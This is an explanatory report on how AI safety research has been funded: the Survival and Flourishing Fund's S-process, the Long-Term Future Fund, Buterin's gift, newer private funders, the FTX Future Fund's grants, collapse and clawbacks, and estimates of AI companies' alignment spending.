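
| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's score for the first dollar | 18 | 16 | 0 |
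| Ben's score for the first dollar | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Grant under the S-process | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Grant if the funder averaged their scores | $175,000 | $125,000 | $0 |

Anna's first $50,000 goes to Alder. That lowers her score for Alder to 16, level with Birch, so her other $100,000 is split equally between the two. All of Ben's money goes to Cedar. By the end, his score for Cedar has fallen from 11 to 5, still above his scores for Alder and Birch, which Anna's grants have reduced to 4.

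Cedar gets half the budget even though Anna thinks it is worthless. Ben controls $150,000 however high or low his scores are, so he does not have to score Cedar as highly as Anna scores her favourites. Only his own comparison of the three organisations affects where his share goes.

If the funder averaged the two sets of scores, Cedar would get nothing. Its average score for the first dollar is 5.5, while Alder and Birch would still score 6 after receiving the whole $300,000.

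The funder's trust in Ben matters as much as Ben's enthusiasm. If the funder assigned $250,000 to Anna and $50,000 to Ben, Alder would receive $150,000, Birch $100,000 and Cedar only $50,000.

The fund now also uses a little averaging, through a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' curves. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), this "Synthetic Mean Recommender" accounted for $3.58m of the $34.33m recommended in 2025.

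### Enthusiasm and its risks

The process was designed to allow results like Cedar's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the designers wanted to fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about, not only those that everyone likes. A committee that needs broad agreement tends to reject unusual proposals, and in a young field some of the best ideas may look unusual. Recommenders must also use the curves to show how much money an organisation could use, not just whether they approve of it.

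The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, with six on a main panel and three each on panels for fairness and freedom. MIRI received $1.607m, of which the freedom panel recommended $1.561m, the main panel $46,000 and the fairness panel nothing. About a third of the organisations received all their money on the recommendation of a single panel.

Tallinn's curves had a large effect on that round. The three people on the freedom panel directed $13.99m, nearly as much as the six on the main panel. The fund had expected the freedom panel to direct $2m to $4m. The fairness panel directed only $1.8m.

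The drawback is that if one recommender badly overestimates an organisation, the others can argue against the grant but cannot veto it. A larger panel makes such a mistake more likely, because more people could make it.

An organisation's results can also vary widely between rounds. The Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, was recommended $653,000 in late 2022, then $69,000 and $4,000 in the two rounds of 2023. MIRI's recommendation was $54,000 in 2024, a thirtieth of what it got the next year. Some of this variation must reflect changes in what the organisations needed or had raised elsewhere. But the panel also changes, and an applicant's result may depend on who is on it.

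To measure this noise, the fund could have two panels judge the same applications separately. Something similar happened in 2023, when Lightspeed Grants, whose largest funder was also Tallinn, ran at the same time. The fund said that the two programmes had similar applicants but different recommenders. However, the organisers combined some of the overlapping awards, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable.

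### Conflicts of interest, and applicants' time

The conflict-of-interest rule prevents recommenders from giving money to their own organisations, but other members of their panel can still do so. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two members of the main panel in 2025, were leaders of MIRI. The freedom panel's large recommendation for MIRI therefore followed the rule, though the two men could still answer the other recommenders' questions.

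Other connections are closer. In early 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $898,000 for Critch's own research at Berkeley. Critch had set up the fund and helped design the S-process. In 2024 Tallinn made an unconditional gift of $200,000 to Zvi Mowshowitz, who served on the freedom panel the following year. The fund publicly lists both payments. Tallinn chooses his panels from a small community in which many people have received his money or hope to, though these payments are not evidence that anyone acted improperly.

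One recommender from late 2021 also worried that most of the round's $9.6m, by their count, went to organisations with obvious links to effective altruism, although the fund has no formal connection to the movement. Recommenders had little time, so they found it easier to trust groups they knew and familiar kinds of plans.

The same recommender warned that the curves reward applicants for asking for too much. By default, the value assigned to each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the last dollar the applicant says it can use. If an organisation can use exactly $200,000 and asks for that amount, its last few thousand dollars score close to zero, and that money will probably go to other applicants. If it claims it could use $400,000, the dollar value at $200,000 is still half what it was at the start, so the organisation has a good chance of getting the full amount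 it needs.

The process takes time for both recommenders and applicants. The late-2021 panel held four meetings that lasted hours each, on top of reading applications and interviewing applicants. One of its recommenders thought applying took little effort compared with the sums on offer, but applicants must also wait for decisions. In 2026, applications closed between April and July for decisions in the autumn. That year Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which will use the S-process with less paperwork and four rounds a year. He helped design the original, so his new version suggests that the complaints about speed have some merit.

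### How much the fund recommends

The fund's own list makes it possible to add up the grants for each year. The total for 2025 comes from its announcement.

| Year | Recommended |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.8m |
| 2020 | $5.4m |
| 2021 | $19.4m |
| 2022 | $18.2m |
| 2023 | $31.2m |
| 2024 | $40.6m |
| 2025 | $34.3m |

Recommendations over the seven years total about $151m. They are closer to commitments than to money paid out. The 2023 figure leaves out $9.62m that Lightspeed Grants organised, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* includes in its total for the second half of that year.

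Some of the money bypassed the S-process. In 2024 the fund created an Initiative Committee, which selects grants without applications and accounted for $16.6m that year, about two fifths of the total. The committee's largest grant was $4m to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for work on safe AI. Another $4.1m came from a special round on devices that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips.

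The 2025 total also includes $9.7m in matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if they raise money from other donors. The software boosted applicants who agreed to take part of their grant this way. Most of MIRI's $1.607m was a matching pledge. Tallinn wanted applicants to raise money more widely because the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested". The recommender from late 2021 had described the opposite problem, that more money was available than any one panel member would have chosen to spend.

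For the same reason, the fund began publishing recommendations beyond Tallinn's budget so that other donors could fund them (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn in the main round, and the expected total rose to $63.64m. Moskovitz was already Coefficient Giving's main funder, so the field's two largest grantmakers became less independent of each other.

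### The share for AI

At first, the fund did not mainly support AI work. In its second round, in late 2019, the forecasting group AI Impacts, the research company Ought and an AI ethics conference received a combined $190,000. The Longevity Research Institute received $160,000 and a meditation project $100,000.

Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money now goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned each of the 89 organisations recommended that year to one or two causes, based on their websites. It estimated that about $29.4m, or 86%, was for AI, with a range of $28.2m to $30.6m depending on how it counted organisations that also did other work. A rougher count by the same person put the share in the main 2024 round at about three quarters. For 2019 to 2023, another outside count found about $53m for AI safety, a little over 60% of the fund's total for those years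 if Lightspeed's grants are included.

These shares cover AI safety broadly, including much work that is not alignment research. The three largest recommendations in 2025 were for the AI Futures Project (which makes forecasts about AI), the AI Policy Institute, and MIRI (which had by then turned largely to policy and communications). These recommendations fit Tallinn's published priorities, which include certifying data centres, making developers legally liable for harm, and building off-switches for AI systems. Recommenders can ignore his priorities, but he decides how much money each of them directs.

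### The Long-Term Future Fund

A few months' salary for one researcher is too small a grant for most of these funders. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's was about $100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, had a median of about $25,000. Many of its recipients were individuals learning the subject, changing careers or doing independent research.

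The fund's managers read applications and decide on them without an elaborate procedure for combining their scores. Their acceptance rate has varied widely. They funded 19% of proposals in one round of 2021 and 54% in another. In 2023 they granted $6.67m, about two thirds of it related to AI safety.

The fund has relied heavily on the large donors, although it looks like an independent alternative to them. In 2022, about 40% of its income came from Open Philanthropy and about half from direct donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended nearly $2.8m for it between 2021 and 2023. Adding the fund's grants to those of Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would therefore count much of the money twice.

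This arrangement lets a large foundation support many small projects without investigating each one. A decision by one backer can also affect hundreds of people who never applied to it. The fund ran short of money in 2023, and by 2025 it was giving only about $3m a year, according to an outside estimate.

### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave $4.4m to MIRI and cryptocurrency usually valued at about $665m to the Future of Life Institute. At that valuation, the second gift was more than four times the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in grants from 2019 to 2025.

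That figure is a poor estimate of what researchers received. It is the value of the coins, and selling a very large holding of one cryptocurrency is likely to push its price down. The institute also works on nuclear weapons and political advocacy, and it could keep much of the money for later years.

The Future of Life Institute announced a programme of grants and fellowships worth $25m, less than 4% of the $665m valuation of Buterin's gift. The fellowships, named after Buterin, support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who study how to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. At least one outside count of AI safety funding includes the $25m for 2021 and leaves out the rest of the gift. This is sensible, because the full amount would far exceed every other source without reflecting how much research was under way.

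The institute also became a funder in the S-process. It funded about $1.5m of the recommended grants in late 2023, mostly to policy groups, and $1m in the 2024 round on AI chips, nearly all to universities.

### Private funders that grew after 2022

Several other private funders started or expanded in the following years. Most of the figures for their 2025 giving are estimates by outsiders, and each figure covers AI safety in the broad sense.

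| Funder | How it chooses | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises rich donors and runs its own funds | over $60m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its staff choose grants and investments | about $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Invites proposals, mostly from academics | $10m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fills urgent gaps for a group of donors | about $10m |
| Manifund | Individuals choose grants in public | about $6m |

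Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, directed more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024. Most of this money belonged to others. Its staff design a giving strategy for a donor and recommend grants, and the donor makes the payments.

Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that started in 2019 under another name. It focuses on AI misuse, whether AI systems could suffer, and how to get advanced systems to cooperate with one another. Unlike most charitable funders, it also invests for profit in those areas.

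Schmidt Sciences' approach is closest to that of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. It made 27 awards through its $10m safety programme. They averaged about $370,000, several times what a typical winner got in 2015, which should make them more attractive to established academics. Most of Schmidt Sciences' other AI work aims to make AI more useful or more capable, so only the safety programme should be counted as funding for this field.

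Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. Its regrantors each have a budget to spend on their own judgement, and a grant can go through in days. As with speculation grants, one enthusiastic person is enough for a grant, but Manifund publishes the proposals and decisions, so anyone can read the reasoning and object.

JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in the same year to pay for work that could not wait for a normal grant round. He raised $30m over three years but has not reported how much the fund paid out, so the $10m in the table is a third of what he raised.

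## What did the FTX Future Fund pay for, and what did its collapse cost?

Many of the private funders that started in 2023 entered a field that had just lost one of its richest donors. The FTX Future Fund made grants from late February to early November 2022. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When the exchange went bankrupt, the grants stopped, and recipients risked having to repay money they had already spent.

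### Three ways of giving

Bankman-Fried had decided at 20 to "earn to give", which meant making as much money as he could to donate it. His fortune was once estimated at more than $22bn. Three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also contributed to the foundation that housed the fund. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund with a team of three, including William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement.

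When it launched, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100m that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1bn. Even the lower figure was about five times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended in 2021. Safe development of AI was one of its many areas of interest, along with pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers. The team's main goal for the year was to test ways of giving away large sums quickly.

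The fund began with an open call for applications, which ran for three weeks from 28 February. It received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4%. The staff had asked for projects that could grow very large, meaning ones that would start small and expand if they worked, but some applicants requested tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once. The staff had also hoped to attract technology founders who were new to the field, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working on these problems. One reader of the results blamed the deadline, which gave people with full-time jobs little time to develop a proposal. The call took about twice as much staff time as planned, and the fund never held another.

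An administrator at the University of California, Irvine could not confirm that the FTX Foundation was a tax-exempt US charity. Other university administrators had to ask on a public forum for details such as the foundation's full name and address.

The team was keener on regranting. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) described giving 21 outsiders budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. By April the programme had more than 100 regrantors, some with as little as $100,000, and more than 60 other people who could recommend grants but had no budget. Staff screened each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the number and quality of their grants.

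The fund did not publish the regrantors' names, unlike Manifund, which later ran a similar programme in public. Some readers defended the secrecy, arguing that applicants would otherwise flatter the regrantors or flood them with requests. One of these readers acknowledged that secrecy also made favouritism more likely and weakened accountability.

The third method was the traditional one, in which staff found projects themselves. They made only 25 such grants and investments by June, but these accounted for more than half of the money.

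### The share for AI

In a progress report that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132m.

| Method | Number | Amount | AI grants | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73m | 1 | $5m |
| All | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

The columns do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but 15% of the money. Effective altruism projects received $34m, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30m. Regrantors, whose names the fund kept private, gave more than a third of their money to AI, while the staff gave about 7%, so regrantors were responsible for much of the fund's AI funding.

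The largest regrant was $5m to Ought, a research company, to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The fund connected the project to alignment because Ought was studying how people could supervise an AI system by checking its process as well as its results. Elicit was also a product for researchers in other subjects, so counting the full $5m as alignment research is generous. If the fund included Ought in its AI category, the other 59 AI regrants averaged only about $100,000.

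Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5m through the open call to support work on alignment theory by him, students and collaborators. The grant was more than four times the size of Stuart Russell's project grant in the 2015 competition. The fund singled out Levine's project as alignment work it might not otherwise have considered.

The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach up to 100 students machine learning and AI safety for nine weeks in the summer. Individual researchers also received money directly, including Thomas Kwa ($37,500 for AI safety research) and Andi Peng ($42,600 for salary and computing). More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Another $50,000 paid for prizes in a competition to detect neural networks that suddenly change their behaviour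 under hidden conditions.

The fund's AI category does not match AI safety exactly. It may include policy work, such as a $1m grant to the Federation of American Scientists for work on both AI and the immigration of skilled workers. But the category's only staff-led grant was worth $5m, so it excludes a $2m staff-led grant to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and provided office space for effective altruist organisations.

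### Why the totals differ

One outside estimate puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $20m up to June 2022 and about $32m up to August. The first figure matches the fund's own report, and the second comes from its grants database. The estimate excludes grants after 1 August because recipients of money paid in the last three months before the bankruptcy were more likely to have to return it.

The $32m differs from both the total the fund promised and the amount researchers kept. The fund continued to make grants after 1 August, so it probably promised more than $32m in total. But it may not have paid all the earlier grants in full, and some recipients returned what they had received.

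*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing the *New York Times*, gives a much larger figure of more than $530m, which FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500m of this was an investment in the AI company Anthropic. The remainder, about $30m, is close to the outside estimate.

*Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the fund had awarded $160m across all causes by 1 September. The database behind these totals was imperfect. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to another charity, listed on the website on 31 August, had later disappeared. The website went offline after the collapse, though archived copies survive.

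### The ten days of the collapse

FTX's collapse began on 2 November 2022, according to ClickOnDetroit's *A timeline of the collapse at FTX* (2024). The news site CoinDesk reported that day that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held a large amount of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. This suggested that the two businesses depended on each other and that Alameda was short of cash. On 6 November Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell all its FTT, and the token's price fell sharply.

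FTX's customers then tried to withdraw $6bn in 72 hours, according to DW's *Crypto exchange giant FTX collapses, CEO resigns*. On 8 November, Binance agreed to buy FTX, subject to an inspection of its accounts. The same day, Bankman-Fried told employees that FTX had effectively paused withdrawals, according to The Block's *FTX collapse timeline*. Binance dropped the deal on 9 November after looking at the accounts.

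The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. They wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses that funded it, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Kahn dates the resignation to Friday, but *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported early on Friday morning that the team had resigned on Thursday.

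FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried resigned as its chief executive. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### How a clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property forms an estate, which lawyers and managers use to repay the people it owes. They can also try to recover money the company paid out before it failed. This is called a clawback, and US law allows it on two main grounds.

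The first ground covers payments that the company made on existing debts during the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. Without this rule, the managers of a failing company could pay their favourite creditors in full and leave the others with little. The period is a year for payments to insiders, such as the company's directors. FTX's 90 days began on 13 August 2022. This ground could apply to a grant payment if the fund already owed the money, for example under a signed agreement.

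The second ground is fraudulent transfer. An estate can recover a payment if the company made it to cheat its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. The recipient does not need to have taken part in any fraud. Federal law covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws often cover about four. Grants are especially vulnerable to recovery because donors normally get nothing of comparable value for their money.

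The fund opened less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so all its grants fell within the two-year period. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* against Bankman-Fried alleged that he had been defrauding customers and investors since at least May 2019, almost three years before the fund opened. The August cut-off in the outside estimate is therefore only a rough guide to which grants were at risk. A grant made in March was still at risk, though less so than one made in September.

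A recipient who acted in good faith is generally protected only to the extent that it gave the company something of value in exchange, and research published for everyone's benefit is unlikely to count for much. Having spent the money does not by itself defeat a claim. But lawyers are expensive, so an estate has little reason to pursue a student for a few thousand dollars, and it may accept partial repayment from a charity that cannot afford more.

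Suppose a small research charity received $200,000 from the fund in May 2022 and $100,000 on 1 September, and was promised another $300,000 for 2023. By the time of the bankruptcy, it had spent $240,000 on salaries and had $60,000 left. The estate might claim the September payment under the 90-day rule, or all $300,000 as a fraudulent transfer. To repay the full amount, the charity would have to find $240,000 elsewhere, and some of its other donors may have restricted their gifts to particular projects.

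If the charity offers the remaining $60,000 and the estate accepts it as full settlement, the charity can continue. It has still lost $360,000 it planned to spend: the $60,000 it returned and the $300,000 that never arrived. If the two sides don't settle, the charity may have to keep money in reserve for a long time, because an estate normally has two years after the bankruptcy filing to sue.

### Grants returned

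Some recipients returned money without waiting for a lawsuit. According to Longterm Wiki, the Alignment Research Center returned its $1.25m grant because it thought the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors". The site is machine-written, and its own check found that the cited source did not support the claim. Elsewhere, though, Longterm Wiki summarises a page on which the centre disclosed its FTX funding.

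The Center for AI Safety may have had more at stake. According to Longterm Wiki, FTX paid it $6.5m between May and September 2022 and the estate later investigated the payments, but the site's check marked this claim as unsupported too. If the dates are right, some of the money may have arrived within the 90-day period and the rest before it. An investigation would not mean that the charity had to repay anything.

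Effective Ventures, the group of charities that included the Centre for Effective Altruism and was central to the effective altruism movement, settled with the FTX estate. It agreed to pay an amount equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Future Fund had awarded the centre about $14m, its second-largest published grant. Most of this grant was not for AI safety, since the centre ran conferences and supported student groups, but many people had entered the field through those activities.

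Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, avoided this difficulty by refusing the $7.5m the fund had offered it. Its director, Max Roser, told Kahn that the trustees made the decision after carrying out checks on the donor. He did not say what the checks had found, so the refusal is not evidence that the trustees had detected the fraud.

The returned grants helped to repay FTX's customers, though this money proved less necessary than expected in 2022. In May 2024 the estate estimated that it owed $11.2bn and would have between $14.5bn and $16.3bn to distribute, according to ClickOnDetroit. By then, Effective Ventures had agreed to its settlement.

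### Grants promised but not paid

Other recipients had nothing to return because their money had not arrived. Some had received only part of it, since large grants are often paid in instalments. Building a Stronger Future, a separate foundation that Bankman-Fried had set up with his brother, had awarded the news organisation ProPublica $5m to report on pandemics. ProPublica received the first instalment in February 2022, but after the collapse it learned that those due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. It promised its staff that it would continue the work with other money.

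A researcher living on a single grant could not do the same. By June the Future Fund had made more than 30 grants to help people train or change careers, some worth a year's salary or more. One regrantor persuaded Braden Leach, a law student who had a pending offer from a law firm, to work on biosecurity policy instead. The fund approved his $175,000 grant within 24 hours so he could decide in time. People who made similar choices to work on AI safety had taken much of the risk themselves. If a grant stopped halfway, they could lose the new job after giving up the old one.

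It is unclear how much the fund left unpaid. The $160m it had awarded by September included a $10m investment in a vaccine company and a $7.5m pledge that Our World in Data had refused. In June the staff expected to make about $25m of further grants soon, and some of those applicants may have begun planning before they had a firm promise.

### Grants that people had counted on

The largest loss was probably money the fund had not yet promised to anyone. It awarded about $20m for AI in its first four months. At that pace, it would have given about $60m a year, more than the $46m that Open Philanthropy awarded for AI safety in 2023. One outside review estimated the loss across all causes at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what people had expected before the collapse.

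These are estimates of funding that people expected but never received, and they are much less certain than the value of an unpaid grant. The fund might have slowed down after its early giving. Regrantors had more than $100m available for their trial but had used only about $31m by mid-June, and more than half of them had made no grants. The fund had also told regrantors that their programme was an experiment, and it might have ended the programme.

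Calling this money a loss to charity is also morally questionable. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking customers' deposits to cover Alameda's debts and pay for houses and political donations. If the fund's grants also depended on those deposits, researchers had been counting on money that belonged to FTX's customers.

### What the other funders did

Within weeks of the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited people and organisations that had lost FTX money to apply for emergency help. It also temporarily paused most new commitments in the areas it had shared with the Future Fund, because there were now more good projects to choose from and less money available overall. When it resumed, it set a higher standard for new grants.

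Good Ventures paid the Alignment Research Center $1.25m in the year to June 2023, exactly the amount that the centre reportedly returned to FTX. The payment looks like a direct replacement for the FTX money, though the match may be a coincidence.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund could already pay quickly through its speculation grants. Together with Lightspeed Grants, it recommended nearly $23m more in 2023 than in 2022. That increase was larger than the AI total in the Future Fund's June report, but it covered all causes, and Tallinn had been giving more each year since before the collapse.

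New grantmakers provided much less money. Lightspeed, Manifund's regranting programme, the Foresight Institute's AI safety fund and Meta Charity Funders planned to give a total of $8.5m to $9.7m in 2023. Some of that came from donors who would have supported similar work anyway, and Meta Charity Funders did not focus on AI. Lightspeed alone received about 600 applications.

The Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious alternative for individual researchers, but in September 2023 it expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month for the next six months. Open Philanthropy was then replacing its direct support for the fund with a promise to match other people's donations, up to $3.5m. It did this to make the two organisations more independent of each other, but the timing was bad for applicants who had lost FTX money.

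According to one forecast from mid-2023, the main effective altruist funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year than in 2022. Other observers agreed that spending would probably fall, but thought Open Philanthropy would give more than forecast. New funding therefore probably did not fully replace FTX's in the first year, though nobody traced each former grantee to see who found new funding and who left the field.

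### The investment in Anthropic

FTX invested $500m in Anthropic, about 25 times what the Future Fund reported giving to AI by June 2022. FTX received shares it could later sell, and Anthropic could spend the money on safety research or on building and selling AI systems. Counting the investment with the grants would therefore greatly overstate AI safety philanthropy in 2022.

In the bankruptcy, a charity that had spent its grant on salaries had nothing to hand over in place of the cash, but FTX's estate already owned the Anthropic shares, which had risen in value. The estate sold them to other investors in stages during 2024 for a total of about $1.3bn, to repay FTX's creditors, most of whom were its customers. Anthropic kept the original $500m, and the researchers and charities that had lost their grants had no claim on the profit.

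## How much have AI companies spent on alignment research?

Outsiders cannot tell how much any large AI company spends on safety research, including how much of FTX's $500m Anthropic spent on it. A detailed estimate from 2023 put four companies' alignment and safety spending at about $32m a year, but it relies on guesses about how many people worked on safety and leaves out most of their computing. In July 2023 OpenAI promised alignment research a share of its computing that may have been worth more than $1bn. People who worked with the team responsible say the team received only a small part of that share.

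### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI began as a charity, so its early income is easier to trace than its competitors'. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it in December 2015 and agreed that safety should be a "first-class requirement". Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100m. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number to "avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing $1bn and offered to cover whatever other donors did not give.

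The named backers included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Peter Thiel, the investor Reid Hoffman and Amazon. OpenAI said in its announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1bn in the next few years. TechStory repeats a count from tax filings of $133.2m in donations up to 2021, about 13% of the $1bn. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with that count, with less than $45m coming from Musk and more than $90m from everyone else.

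Musk's exact contribution is less certain. In FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a federal judge put it at about $38m in January 2026. That included $12.7m for office rent between 2016 and 2020 and payments of $5m a quarter in 2016 and 2017. The total without rent equals about five quarterly payments. But Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reported that an earlier ruling in the same case referred to more than $44m.

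The difference is hard to resolve from tax filings alone because Musk gave through intermediaries. His first gifts went to YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for tax-exempt status. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, and the charity that runs such a fund may be listed as the donor.

Musk suspended his quarterly payments in 2017 during an argument over who would control OpenAI and whether it should become a business. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs in the meantime. OpenAI tried to raise $100m in 2018 but raised just under $50m, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The main donors that year included Hoffman's foundation, Amazon's cloud computing business, Bankman-Fried's trading firm Alameda Research, and Good Ventures, which paid for Open Philanthropy's $30m grant.

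By then the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, and it moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1bn, more than seven times what the charity ever raised from donors. In 2021 the charity received $3,066 in donations.

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken its commitment to remain a nonprofit. According to Fortune (2026), a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether his gifts had legally bound OpenAI to that commitment. The charity still exists, and OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that it became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders.

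The $133.2m is a fairly reliable figure for what donors gave OpenAI, but a poor estimate of its spending on alignment research, because OpenAI did not publish how much of the money went to alignment.

### Safety teams inside the companies

Companies employed alignment researchers before OpenAI became a business. At the end of 2016, Farquhar estimated that DeepMind had three to four full-time safety researchers. By March 2017, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were working at OpenAI. These groups were small enough that the academics and charities in the field could name most of the people in them.

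The next large change came from a dispute at OpenAI. Amodei was its vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy. During the negotiations with Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the promise in OpenAI's charter that the company might one day stop competing with another project and help it instead. Amodei later found that the deal would let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, which he thought betrayed most of the charter. Altman told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that he did not remember Amodei confronting him about this. They reported the dispute in a 2026 *New Yorker* article, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*.

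The Amodeis left OpenAI in 2020, according to Fortune (2025), and founded Anthropic with other former colleagues in 2021. By the end of 2024, investors had put more than $7bn into the company. Although Anthropic's founders cared a great deal about safety, counting all of the company's spending as safety spending would include the cost of developing its commercial models.

### What counts as alignment spending

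An AI company's accounts, if it publishes any, do not separate the salaries of people who work on alignment from those of other researchers. Many employees also divide their time between alignment and other research. A charity's tax return at least shows its total spending.

Spending on computing is even harder to assign. Researchers at a company share the same processors, and managers decide how much each team may use. Managers at OpenAI reviewed these budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra capacity in between. Without internal records, an outsider cannot tell whether a processor was used in a given month for alignment experiments or for training a new product. The company also has to decide which teams to charge for a large model that several of them use.

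Even AI companies' internal records might not show how much they spent on alignment, because some of the work also improves their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, rewards a system for giving answers that people prefer. This makes the system more likely to do what its users want, which is close to the definition of alignment, but it also makes a chatbot more pleasant and useful, so customers will pay for it. A company would probably do much of this work even if nobody there worried about losing control of AI.

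There are good reasons to count training with human feedback anyway. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) describes it as one of three parts of OpenAI's earlier alignment programme, along with training AI systems to help people evaluate answers and training them to do alignment research. Leaving it out would mean excluding alignment work because it is useful. If the later methods build on it, the total would also omit part of the same research programme.

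Critics reply that this kind of work does little about the dangers that led donors to fund the field. OpenAI partly agreed, writing in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it expected human feedback to fail for systems much smarter than people, because people could not reliably supervise them. Some critics argue that techniques for steering AI increase the risk, because they make powerful systems useful enough to sell before anyone knows how to control them fully.

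Whether to count human feedback should depend on what the total is for. It belongs in a measure of all the work done to make AI follow people's intentions, but not in a comparison with charitable grants, which are meant to pay for research that the market would not support. Including a company's product work in that comparison would make the neglected part of the field look much better funded than it was.

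### The estimate of $32m a year

The 2023 estimate was calculated without company accounts, by multiplying the likely size of each company's safety team by the likely cost of each employee. In effect, it estimates what it would cost a charity to employ the same people.

The estimate used a rule of thumb that an employee costs about twice their salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30% to a salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. Total spending was 1.6 times the wage bill at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, a charity that does alignment experiments.

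| Company | People on safety | Cost per person | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6m–$15m |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9m–$20m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2m–$32m |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2m–$5.5m |
| All four | 25–95 | | $19m–$54m |

Conjecture, founded in 2022 with $25m of venture capital, was much smaller than the others, with 21 employees compared with Anthropic's 164. The author took each company's total headcount from LinkedIn but had to guess how many employees worked on safety.

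The central estimate for all four companies was $32m, and a rough calculation gives a similar total of $30.5m. The middle of the range for Anthropic is 25 people, who would cost $15m at $600,000 each. The same calculation gives $7.5m for OpenAI, $5m for DeepMind and $3m for Conjecture.

The ranges in the last column are wider than the team sizes alone would produce, because the author also treated the costs as uncertain. The range for all four companies is narrower than the sum of the individual ranges, which would be about $12m to $73m. This is reasonable if the errors are independent, because the author is unlikely to have overestimated all four companies at once. But the author guessed all four team sizes in the same way. If that method missed people who worked on safety under other job titles, it would have missed them at all four companies, and the true uncertainty would be larger.

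The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Anthropic's median salary is given as $360,000, so the doubling rule would put the cost per person at $720,000 and raise the middle estimate for Anthropic from $15m to $18m.

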